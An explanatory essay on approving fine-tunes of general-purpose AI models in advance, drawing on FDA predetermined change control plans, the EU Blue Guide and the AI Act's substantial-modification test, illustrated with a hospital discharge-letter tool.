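# Approving fine-tunes of AI models in advance, on the model of medical device change control

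## Fine-tuning, and what it means to approve a change in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device that contains machine learning can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes to the device at the same time as the device itself. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the changes and how the maker will test each one, and a change that follows the plan needs no new application. Fine-tuning poses a comparable problem. It means training an already trained AI model further, usually on a small dataset, to change how it behaves. Companies fine-tune general-purpose AI models, which the EU AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and every fine-tune produces a version that nobody has yet assessed. Regulators or AI developers could try to approve such versions in advance, much as the FDA does with device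 changes.

Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a tool for drafting discharge letters, built on a model that an AI company trained and runs on its own servers. The supplier sent that company a few thousand old letters and now rents a version of the model fine-tuned to write like one hospital's doctors. A second hospital signs up, with its own abbreviations and letter template, so the supplier wants to fine-tune again. In the spring the first hospital changes its template, which means a third round. Does someone have to examine each new version before a doctor relies on it, and could that person have approved all three before the first one existed?

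### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network, compares the output with the desired one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules, and the file of weights contains only numbers.

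Most of a model's general ability comes from a first stage called pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is cheap beside that. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite work in which it typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The model that a fine-tune starts from is its base model. (Some authors keep that term for the raw product of pre-training. Commercial customers usually start from a later version, which the developer has already fine-tuned to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests.)

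Fine-tunes differ in the signal that drives the training. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example prompts with correct answers, which for the letters tool would be doctors' notes paired with the finished letters. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and pushes the model towards the better one. OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends this for tone and for summaries that should focus on the right things. Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model produces its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A grader for discharge letters might check that every drug in the notes also appears in the letter. In distillation, the signal comes from the outputs of a stronger model, sometimes from as few as 1,000 examples.

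The other choice is which numbers to change. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. The most popular alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula: each weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two much smaller matrices and γ is a fixed scaling factor. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and together they hold about 131,000 numbers. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added. Because the original weights stay as they were, one server can hold a single copy of the base model and many customers' adapters at once. The letters supplier could have one adapter for each hospital.

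A small adapter can make a large difference to a model. In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and fell behind only when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, they matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, the smallest possible. The experiments measured how well the models learned the intended task, not side effects, but they are enough to rule out using adapter size as a proxy for safety.

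### Changes that leave the weights alone

A customer can also change a product's behaviour without any training. The supplier might rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each request, or give the model a tool for looking up drug names. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, order these options from shallowest to deepest, starting with prompts and settings, then retrieval of documents from the customer's own files, then fine-tuning, and finally distillation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguish changes to the weights from better prompts and added tools, which may improve performance on some tasks but do not modify the underlying model. LoRA counts as fine-tuning under this distinction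 even though it leaves the original weights intact, because the model that answers the doctor runs on the sum of the original weights and the ones LoRA adds.

Some designers of AI systems think that only changes that leave the model's weights alone can be governed. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes AI agents for credit decisions that may revise their own instructions and tool logic but may never fine-tune. The paper argues that reviewers expect a change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to roll it back, and that a weight update does not naturally come with any of these. On this view, a weight update is continuous and does not break down into named changes, and reviewers cannot compare two versions line by line.

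I think this is about half right for a hosted adapter.

Deleting the adapter restores the base model exactly, and the training data and job record can document the cause. But no reviewer can read an adapter and see what it changed, so tests have to supply all the information a reviewer would get from reading a prompt. Prompts need tests too because, as the same paper acknowledges, identical instructions can produce different behaviour if the company hosting the model changes it.

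### Fine-tuning services and downloadable weights

A fine-tuning service lets customers fine-tune a developer's model without receiving its weights. On OpenAI's platform, the customer collects examples, uploads them, starts a training job and evaluates the result. OpenAI runs the training, stores the fine-tuned model and serves all its answers. OpenAI can inspect, refuse or withdraw the fine-tune at each of these steps.

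When a model's weights are downloadable, the customer has a copy and can train it on any machine it likes. The original developer may never learn that a fine-tune exists. Williams and colleagues say more generally that developers of open models are less likely to have oversight or control of later modifications.

Some products fall between the two. Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs a service called Tinker, and its documentation, *Manage Checkpoints*, explains how customers can export the weights they have trained and use them elsewhere. The company therefore controls the training but not what customers do with the weights after downloading them. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the full weights of the company's own model, Inkling, are also available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, so customers can fine-tune that model without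 using Tinker.

Hosted services can also end. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep running only until the base model shuts down. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, one of the models it offers for supervised fine-tuning, on 14 January 2027. A supplier that had built its letters tool on GPT-4.1 would have to move to another model and start its testing again, whatever approval it held for the old one.

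### Three ways to control changes

Change control means managing changes to something that already works. An organisation sets an assessed version as the baseline against which it will judge later ones. Someone proposes a change, someone tests the changed version, and someone with authority releases or rejects it.

Some university IT departments approve routine changes in advance by having a board judge the kind of change rather than each individual change. Under Boston University's *Engineering IT Change Management*, an advisory board approves certain standard changes beforehand on the basis of a "change model", while a normal change goes to a manager or the board each time. Metro State's *Change Enablement* limits the standard category to low-risk, routine changes with a documented procedure, which don't need a new assessment each time.

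If a regulator reviewed every change, the letters supplier would submit each hospital's version and wait. This gives the reviewer the most information, because they can test the finished version. The problem is the number of versions to review. According to figures collected by Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modifications, grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Only some of those customers fine-tune, but those who do may retrain several times a year.

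At the other extreme, the supplier trains and releases as it pleases until someone is harmed, and the courts then decide whether it took reasonable care. This spares regulators from writing rules for risks they cannot yet describe, and it places no burden on suppliers whose fine-tunes turn out to be harmless. But an injured patient would know far less about the model than the companies that built it, and would have to show that the wrong dose in the letter came from carelessness in the fine-tune rather than an error by the doctor. Williams and colleagues add that this branch of law develops slowly.

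Approving listed changes in advance is the middle course. A reviewer assesses a kind of change once, such as "retraining on a new hospital's letters to match its template", and sets the tests and limits that each new version must meet. The supplier then runs the tests itself and releases the versions that pass. This suits changes that recur, but the earlier approval would not cover a new purpose, such as suggesting diagnoses. That use might also break the model developer's rules. OpenAI, for example, states that its services are not intended for the personalised diagnosis or treatment of any medical condition.

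### Who approves, and who makes the change

A scheme for fine-tunes could take several forms, depending on who writes the list of permitted changes. In the form closest to device practice, the developer submits a plan for its model to a regulator, and customers may fine-tune within the approved plan. Williams and colleagues sketch a similar scheme, in which the developer would prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The case would leave some margin for later modification, and a customer would show that its version stays within those bounds.

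A developer could also write the list on its own and put it in its contracts. This needs no new law, and many developers already state in their licences and terms which modifications they permit. But a clause that forbids customers to circumvent safety features is much less specific than a list of permitted fine-tunes with a test for each, and no outsider has to agree that the developer set the right limits.

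A regulator could instead publish a list that applies to any model. A small supplier would then not need to file its own application or rely on a developer's cooperation. But the regulator would have to write tests that make sense for models it has never examined, and fine-tuning on the same thousand letters may affect two models differently.

All of these forms run into a difference from medical devices that matters more than any detail of procedure. A device maker changes its own product. It holds the weights, the training data and the test results, and it can write the plan, carry it out and answer for it. A fine-tuning customer changes someone else's product. The letters supplier knows the hospital and its letters, but knows little about how the AI company trained the model or made it refuse dangerous requests. The AI company has the opposite problem. As Williams and colleagues observe,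 customers may weaken a model's safeguards without noticing, and developers are unlikely to foresee every modification. (Who is legally liable when a fine-tune causes harm is a further question, and the contract between the two may affect the answer.)

Hacker and Holweg treat the output of a customised model as the joint product of the developer and the customer, and would divide the testing between them. The developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks, and the customer tests the adapted model in the setting where it will be used. They also want the developer to keep the base version, so that investigators can rerun a harmful prompt and see whether the fault was there before the fine-tune. This division is sensible but incomplete. The developer has tested only the base model, and the supplier has tested the fine-tuned model only on letters, so neither set of tests would show whether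 the training had changed how the model handles some quite different request. A workable scheme has to require someone to rerun the general tests on the fine-tuned model.

### Whether any regulator does this yet

No regulator appears to run such a scheme for general-purpose models, but the evidence is thin, especially for China, the UK and the individual US states, where a scheme could exist without having drawn much notice. The evidence is clearer for the EU. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) compares the FDA's plans with the AI Act's provision for planned changes, but that provision covers high-risk AI systems. Under it, a change that the provider foresaw in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. For general-purpose models, the European Commission looks at compute instead. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), using more than a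 third of the original training compute for a modification is an indication that the result is a new model. The hospital adapters would fall far below that threshold, which does not depend on how well they work.

In the closest thing to an official discussion, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider whether the provider of a general-purpose model could foresee certain kinds and amounts of alteration and arrange in advance for the altered model to comply. One way would be to calculate a bound on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will be developed soon, because in deep learning it is generally impossible to guarantee what further training will do before seeing the new data.

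That is a strong objection to approving a fine-tune based on a prediction, but a weaker one to the medical device approach, which does not depend on predictions. Under an FDA plan, the maker retrains and then tests against acceptance criteria, which are limits set before the change. FDA guidance recommends that the maker record a version that fails and not release it. So the letters supplier would need to know which results are acceptable and have tests that catch unacceptable ones, but it would not need to know beforehand what the next round of training will do to the model. That looks achievable for the letters themselves, but much harder for everything else a general-purpose model can do.

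## How the FDA approves changes to a device in advance

If a change to a medical device sold in the United States could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or would alter its intended use in a major way, the company must file a new submission with the FDA and wait for a decision before selling the changed version. This rule often applies to software that learns from data, because makers usually retrain a model to change its accuracy, and for a diagnostic tool a change in accuracy is a change in effectiveness.

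The kind of submission depends on how the device first reached the market. Most AI devices have gone through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate" device already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through De Novo classification instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. These devices also have a lower threshold for later changes, since the maker must generally file a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if not significantly. Smaller changes need no submission, but the maker must still document them under its quality system, the procedures it uses to design, test and record its products.

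The FDA takes months to decide on a submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a review of 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, found a median of 151 days for 510(k) clearance and 372 days for De Novo. A maker that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had decided on the last one. Makers also file many submissions for the same device. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, count 53,315 supplements for the 1,678 devices of all kinds that had premarket approval by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device.

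### From a discussion paper to section 515C

In April 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in a discussion paper, as a way to avoid repeated submissions. The plan has two halves, which cover what may change and how. Some plans use the older names for these, "SaMD Pre-Specifications" and "Algorithm Change Protocol" (SaMD stands for software as a medical device). The FDA promised guidance in a January 2021 action plan, but Congress passed legislation before the FDA issued any.

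On 29 December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gave the FDA express authority to approve plans for future changes to a device. A change that is consistent with an approved or cleared plan does not need the supplement or new 510(k) it would otherwise require. The device must stay within its intended use, and a device with 510(k) clearance must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require labelling, performance requirements for the changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan. In March 2024 *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024) added the exception to the FDA's regulations. Section 515C does not mention De Novo devices, so the FDA relies on its general De Novo powers for those and expects to write special controls for each type of device.

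The FDA first gave detailed advice in draft guidance in April 2023, which covered only machine learning. It published the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024), on 4 December 2024. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) considered the most noteworthy difference to be the title, which the FDA had widened from machine learning to AI in general. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title on 18 August 2025, and this is the version to cite today (FDA, 2025).

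The reissue keeps the same basic scheme, and a plan still has the same three parts. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists the same elements as the December 2024 text, including a decision flowchart and appendices with example scenarios. Drafters can therefore still use the December text as a guide to the detail, provided they check its wording against the reissue. However, most quality system references copied from the December text will point to withdrawn provisions, because a separate regulation, in force since 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and withdraws most of the older requirements.

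Section 515C and the regulations are legally binding, but FDA guidance is not. When the FDA writes in guidance that a maker "should" do something, it is only recommending it, and the maker may propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published five guiding principles for plans covering machine learning devices. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* described them as a foundation for harmonising the rules internationally. Under the principles, makers should define anticipated changes clearly and choose changes that can be verified, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. The document sets out principles only, and a plan the FDA has authorised gives its maker no permission in Canada or Britain.

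### The three parts of a plan

A plan begins with the description of modifications, where the maker lists each change it intends to make, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether software or people will make each change.

The modification protocol covers the work itself, and the FDA wants it to address four matters for every change on the list.

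**Data management.** The maker explains how it will collect, label, store and divide new data. Engineers train the model on one set of data, use a tuning set to choose between candidate models, and measure the final version on a test set that the developers have never had access to. The test data should generally come from different clinical sites. If the maker wants to use one test set for several updates, the FDA asks how it will stop its engineers from learning too much about that set, because repeatedly choosing the version that scores best on the same cases gradually fits the model to those cases. The maker also has to define the reference standard, the method for establishing the right answer in each case, such as a panel of radiologists with a rule for settling disagreements.

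For **retraining**, the maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger a new round of training, such as a certain quantity of new data or evidence that incoming patients no longer resemble earlier ones. The maker must justify each change it intends to make to the structure of the network.

**Performance evaluation.** For each change, the maker sets out the study design, measurements, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. It tests what the change should improve and also what the change should leave alone but might disturb. It compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If each update were allowed to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy and were compared only with the version before it, five updates could all pass and together lose five points.

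A version that fails its tests stays off the market, but the maker may run them again if an investigation finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. Anyone judging a plan should read this clause closely, because a company that wants to release an update has a motive to find such a cause.

**Update procedures.** The maker describes how it will install the new version, revise the labelling, tell users what has changed and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for rolling back an update.

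The last part of the plan is the impact assessment. The maker compares the device with each change made alone to the unchanged device, and weighs the benefits and risks, including unintended bias. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens when all of them are in place. For example, one of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its maker plans to retrain the model and to support more X-ray machines. Testing each change alone would show how the retrained model does on the old machines and how the old model does on the new ones, but not how the retrained model does on the new machines.

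A traceability table ties the list of changes to the protocol. The FDA's sample, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Planned change | Data management | Retraining | Performance evaluation | Update procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | Method A | Method D | Method G | Method J |
| Change 2 | Method A | Method E | Method H | Method J |
| Change 3 | Method B | Method F | Method I | Method J |

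Each row gives complete instructions for one change, with page references for the methods. Changes can share a method, as changes 1 and 2 do for handling data, but in this sample each change has its own performance test. A reviewer can spot a planned change that has no test because its cell is empty. If a partner hospital later stops supplying the scans that method A depends on, the maker can see from the table that it can no longer make changes 1 and 2 under the plan, while change 3 is unaffected.

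### Which changes qualify

The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. The changes should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. Typical changes improve performance by retraining on new data of the same kind, make the device compatible with more equipment, or improve results for a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. The guidance covers only changes significant enough to need a submission, since a maker can carry out smaller ones without one.

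The statute requires a plan to keep the device within its intended use. The FDA generally wants a plan to stay within the indications for use as well, which are narrower and cover the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for. The agency thinks most changes to the indications would be hard to assess in advance, but it may allow a few, such as specifying that the device also works with an additional component.

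The FDA's hypothetical examples show where the line falls:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Running on more phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a thermographic camera, or selling a version for patients |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity after retraining, and support for more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |
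| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder examinations | Significantly higher sensitivity and specificity | Claiming better performance in a subset of children |
| Cancer imaging system sold with an imaging drug | Faster detection, with sensitivity and specificity above set levels | Using data from patients outside the intended population, or a new dosing regimen |

In the collapsed lung case, the maker retrained on the same database of images and got the same sensitivity and specificity as for feeding tubes. The new function still needs a new submission because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs. The ultrasound case is even stricter, because the device is already meant for children, among other patients, and the maker only wants to tell customers that it now works better for some of them. That also needs a new submission, since the plan did not include the claim.

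Authorised plans can leave more of the engineering open than these examples suggest. Carvalho and colleagues describe the plan for Clarius OB AI, which takes measurements of a fetus from ultrasound images. It covers four changes: a new model architecture, new training methods, new ways of processing the model's output, and compatibility with updated versions of the company's scanner. The plan for SleepStageML, which identifies sleep stages from recordings of brain activity, covers new training data, architectures and training objectives, all to improve performance for the same patients. Both makers fixed the purpose of the change and the test of success, but kept considerable freedom over the method. A maker apparently does not have to know every technical step beforehand for a change to count as "specific".

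The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, followed much the same process when it retrained the software under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

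Proposing a plan poses little risk to the device's own authorisation. If the FDA and the maker cannot resolve problems with the plan, the maker can withdraw it and the FDA may still authorise the device. Makers can also discuss a draft plan with the agency beforehand through an FDA Q-Submission, although this feedback does not authorise the plan or the device.

### Automatic updates and site-specific updates

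A plan must state whether people or software will carry out each change. In a manual update, someone reviews the retrained version and decides whether to release it. In an automatic update, software retrains the model and puts the result into use without waiting for a person. The industry often calls this continuous learning. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but treats them as more complex. It recommends that makers set boundaries on how far such an update may go and discuss them with the agency first.

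The maker must also state whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA calls a change global if all devices receive it and local if the maker adapts devices to a particular hospital or patient. For local changes, the plan should explain which conditions justify a separate version, and the labelling should tell users about changes specific to their site. Fine-tuning a discharge letter tool for one hospital would count as a manual, local change. Device regulators therefore already have a category for versions that differ between customers, although a single maker produces all of those versions.

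### A planned change that keeps its cover

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is software for intensive care units. It takes readings such as heart rhythm and blood pressure from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms, but a model that raises fewer alarms may also miss more unstable patients. The plan therefore requires that the false alarm rate fall significantly and that sensitivity, the share of real cases the software catches, stay within a set margin of the original device's.

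The FDA's example uses letters in place of numbers, but the agency expects real plans to give specific figures wherever possible. Suppose the original device catches 90 per cent of real cases and the plan allows a new version to be up to 2 percentage points worse. The maker retrains the model, and the new version catches 89.5 per cent of the real cases in the test data. Because any test uses a limited number of patients, the maker also calculates a range of plausible values for the difference between the two versions. If the range runs from 1.4 points worse to 0.4 points better, the new version passes because even the bad end is within 2 points. With a smaller test set, the same 89.5 per cent might come with a range from 2.8 points worse to 1.8 points better. The new version would then fail because a loss of more than 2 points would still be plausible.

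In the FDA's first scenario, the false alarm rate falls significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin. The maker updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version without a submission. The maker's stated aim is to maintain or increase sensitivity, but the acceptance criterion allows a small loss. A reviewer who approves such a plan accepts that possible loss in advance, and should ask how many more patients the device could miss within that margin.

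An unexpected improvement to the same device can fall outside the plan. The maker retrains the model again and finds that the false alarm rate and sensitivity have not changed, but that the software can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker needs a new submission, because prediction is an addition to the indications for use and the plan contains no method for testing predictions. Testing whether an alarm sounds at the right moment would not show how far ahead a warning is reliable, or what doctors should do with a warning about a patient who still looks well.

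### A planned change that loses its cover

Another hypothetical device recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider can program into the machine. When the FDA authorised the device, the maker had too little data on patients with one condition. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model for those patients once it has more data, with versions adapted to different sites. The goal is to improve treatment by keeping the variability of two breathing measurements within a set range.

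The maker collects the data, retrains the model and uses the criteria in the protocol to check the recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events. If the new version meets the criteria, the maker can install it without a submission to the FDA, but only at the sites concerned and with labelling that explains how the model takes account of local experience.

In the other scenario, the maker makes exactly the change it planned, for the same patients, but cannot use the reference standard in its protocol and has to substitute another. The advance approval no longer covers the change, so the maker needs a new submission before it can release the version.

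The retrained model may be just as good in both cases, but the evidence has changed. If the protocol called for three specialists to agree on the correct settings and the maker could find only one, a score of 95 per cent would measure the model against one specialist's opinion instead of the agreement of three. The acceptance criterion that the FDA approved would then no longer measure what the agency expected. The FDA never saw the new version and relied on the test, so a different test would need its own review.

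### What a deviation means in law

The FDA considers a maker's failure or inability to follow its authorised plan a deviation. Examples include failures in data management or retraining, and failure to meet the performance criteria. A maker that tests a new version, finds that it fails and keeps it off the market is presumably still following its plan, but releasing that version anyway would be a deviation.

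A maker can skip a planned change, or file an ordinary submission for it instead, without deviating from the plan. Changes too small to need a submission are not deviations either.

A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, legal terms that can apply even if nobody has tampered with the device or labelled it falsely in the everyday sense. US law prohibits companies from introducing such devices into interstate commerce, and the FDA can respond by seizing them or seeking an injunction, among other measures. A maker that thinks its deviation is insignificant may discuss it with the FDA's reviewers, but a significant change will probably need a new submission.

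The maker cannot solve the problem by amending the plan without telling the FDA. The FDA records each plan's title and version number in its authorisation letter, and a change to the plan will generally need a new submission. A maker that had foreseen trouble with its reference standard could have put an alternative in the original protocol, with separate acceptance criteria, and asked the FDA to approve both.

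Section 515C also restricts companies that seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their device with one that has a plan. They must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A later version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission. The FDA does not intend to reassess each earlier update at that point, but it wants a summary of them so that it knows how the device now performs.

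### How many makers use plans

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan, although researchers disagree about how few. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found plans for 43 of them, or 5.4 per cent. The earliest plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

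The researchers also checked what the public could learn about each plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 90 per cent of the plans had a public list of modifications, 83 per cent a modification protocol, 74 per cent a plan for notifying users and 72 per cent an impact assessment. All four elements were public for 72 per cent of the plans, which would be about 31 of the 43. Makers can keep trade secrets out of public documents, so those behind the remaining plans may well have given the FDA everything it asked for. But in more than a quarter of cases, a hospital that wanted to know how its software might change would have found an incomplete public account.

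Carvalho and colleagues report a much lower share. Of the 1,016 AI devices they count as authorised by the end of 2024, 15 had plans, or about 1.5 per cent. Much of the gap arises because their total goes back to 1995, when the FDA authorised the first AI device, long before it could approve a plan. They also mention 53 devices with plans, a figure from a private list kept by Brendan O'Leary, a consultant and former FDA official. That figure includes devices without AI, because section 515C is not limited to AI.

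Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* used the agency's public summaries for 2024, and the regulatory consultancy Innolitics published figures for later periods in its *2025 Year in Review* and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

| Source | Period | AI devices | Devices with a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
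| Carvalho and colleagues | Up to the end of 2024 | 1,016 | 15 | 1.5% |
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 | 5.4% |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 2024 | 168 | 28 | 16.7% |
| Innolitics | 2025 | 295 | 30 | 10% |
| Innolitics | April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 | 14% |

Different periods cannot explain all the differences between these counts. The counts for 2024 and 2025 add up to 58 plans in two years, while Dabek and colleagues found 43 in three. AI devices also cannot have gained 28 plans during 2024 if only 15 had one by the end of that year. Some researchers must have missed plans, or counted devices whose documents merely mention one. For the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics counts records that "referenced" a plan. Public sources also make counting difficult, because the FDA generates its lists from terms in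 public summaries and warns that they may be incomplete, as FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* notes. The safest conclusion is that most new AI devices still reach the market without a plan. The 5.4 per cent figure is probably a fair average for the first three years, or somewhat low, and the share in 2026 may be higher.

Nobody has established why so few makers use plans. Dabek and colleagues found that companies with differing levels of experience had obtained them, which counts against the idea that only specialists can handle the process. They attributed the low numbers to "unidentified barriers".

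Cost may be one reason. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a plan requires regulatory, technical and clinical expertise before the first sale, then continued spending on data systems and monitoring. They worry that small companies will struggle to afford this, and they found no peer-reviewed study that compares the expense with the savings from fewer submissions. Companies may also be wary. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* suggested that they might wait for evidence that plans save time, and the review of devices from 2024 suggests that makers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations.

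The ordinary route may also be good enough for many device makers. A maker that changes its own device can sometimes use a Special 510(k), a shorter submission for changes it can evaluate with well-established methods. Innolitics counted 12 of these for AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, including changes to model outputs and patient populations. A company that updates its product once every two years has little reason to write a change control plan. Plans make more sense for companies that expect to retrain often and know roughly what they will change, and there may not be many of those yet.

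The devices with plans so far also mostly detect, measure or classify something, so a maker can list the outputs that matter and set a limit for each. A maker can't write such a list for a general-purpose model that produces free text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, but apparently none with generative AI, on which the agency published only a discussion paper that August.

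## How EU law tells a routine update from a substantial modification

Under EU product law, a manufacturer assesses a product before selling it. If someone later changes the product so much that the assessment no longer fits, the law treats the result as a new product that needs its own assessment. Smaller changes count as maintenance. In the EU, unlike in the United States, a manufacturer cannot ask a central agency to approve a list of future changes. Anyone who plans to fine-tune a regulated AI system repeatedly therefore needs to know which changes count as maintenance.

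### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The European Commission's "Blue Guide" of 2022 explains how EU product rules work across different kinds of goods. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, summarises the guide's three criteria. An altered product counts as new if:

1. the change alters its original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
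2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
3. someone makes the altered product available on the market, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

A workshop that buys a used dough mixer, replaces the worn motor with an identical one and sells the machine has only repaired it. If the workshop instead fits a motor that turns the blades twice as fast, the guard the manufacturer tested may no longer protect a baker's hand, and the workshop is probably selling a new product.

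A software update can likewise count as maintenance as long as it does not affect compliance with the applicable rules. Even after a substantial modification, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This saves a lot of work with the dough mixer, whose electrical insulation is the same as before, but less with a neural network. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unintentionally, so the manufacturer has to test the model to find out what stayed the same.

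The Blue Guide is not binding. But the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, writes a similar definition into law.

### Software changes in medical devices

The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the member states' device authorities, has published more concrete guidance, MDCG 2020-3, which it revised in 2023. The guidance combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant changes. Significant software changes include adding a diagnostic feature or an algorithm that takes over a step the user used to perform. Routine security updates and fixes for bugs that pose no safety risk are not significant. Retraining is harder to classify using such examples, because it adds no new feature but may change the device's answer for the same patient.

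MDCG 2020-3 covers only devices that still have certificates under the directives that preceded the current Medical Device Regulation. Article 120 of the regulation lets manufacturers keep selling these devices for a transitional period, provided they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose, and the guidance explains what "significant" means. Manufacturers of devices certified under the current regulation generally need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. So a drafter can borrow the flowchart's method but cannot cite its answers as authority on the AI Act.

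EU device law also gives little guidance on planning a series of changes. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that it lacks detail on algorithm change protocols, the older name for modification protocols.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the device regulation that may fill this gap. They would apparently let a manufacturer agree a predetermined change control plan with its notified body. Parliament and the Council do not appear to have adopted the amendments, so manufacturers cannot rely on them yet.

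### The AI Act's test for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first group, which includes many medical devices, covers AI systems that are regulated products, or safety components of such products, where the product needs an outside assessment. The second covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which spans eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement. A tool that only drafts discharge letters is probably in neither group, so its supplier could retrain it without triggering the rules below. If the supplier adapted the tool to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, it would become high-risk, because Annex III includes emergency triage.

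Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The first is that the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The second is that it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose for which the system was assessed. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. After a substantial modification, the system counts as new and must go through conformity assessment again.

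Under the Blue Guide, a change matters if it brings a new hazard or more risk. Article 3(23) refers to changes that affect compliance, without specifying whether the effect must be negative. Read literally, it could cover an update that makes a system more accurate, since accuracy is one of the requirements. A more sensible reading is that a change affects compliance when the old assessment no longer supports the conclusion that the system complies.

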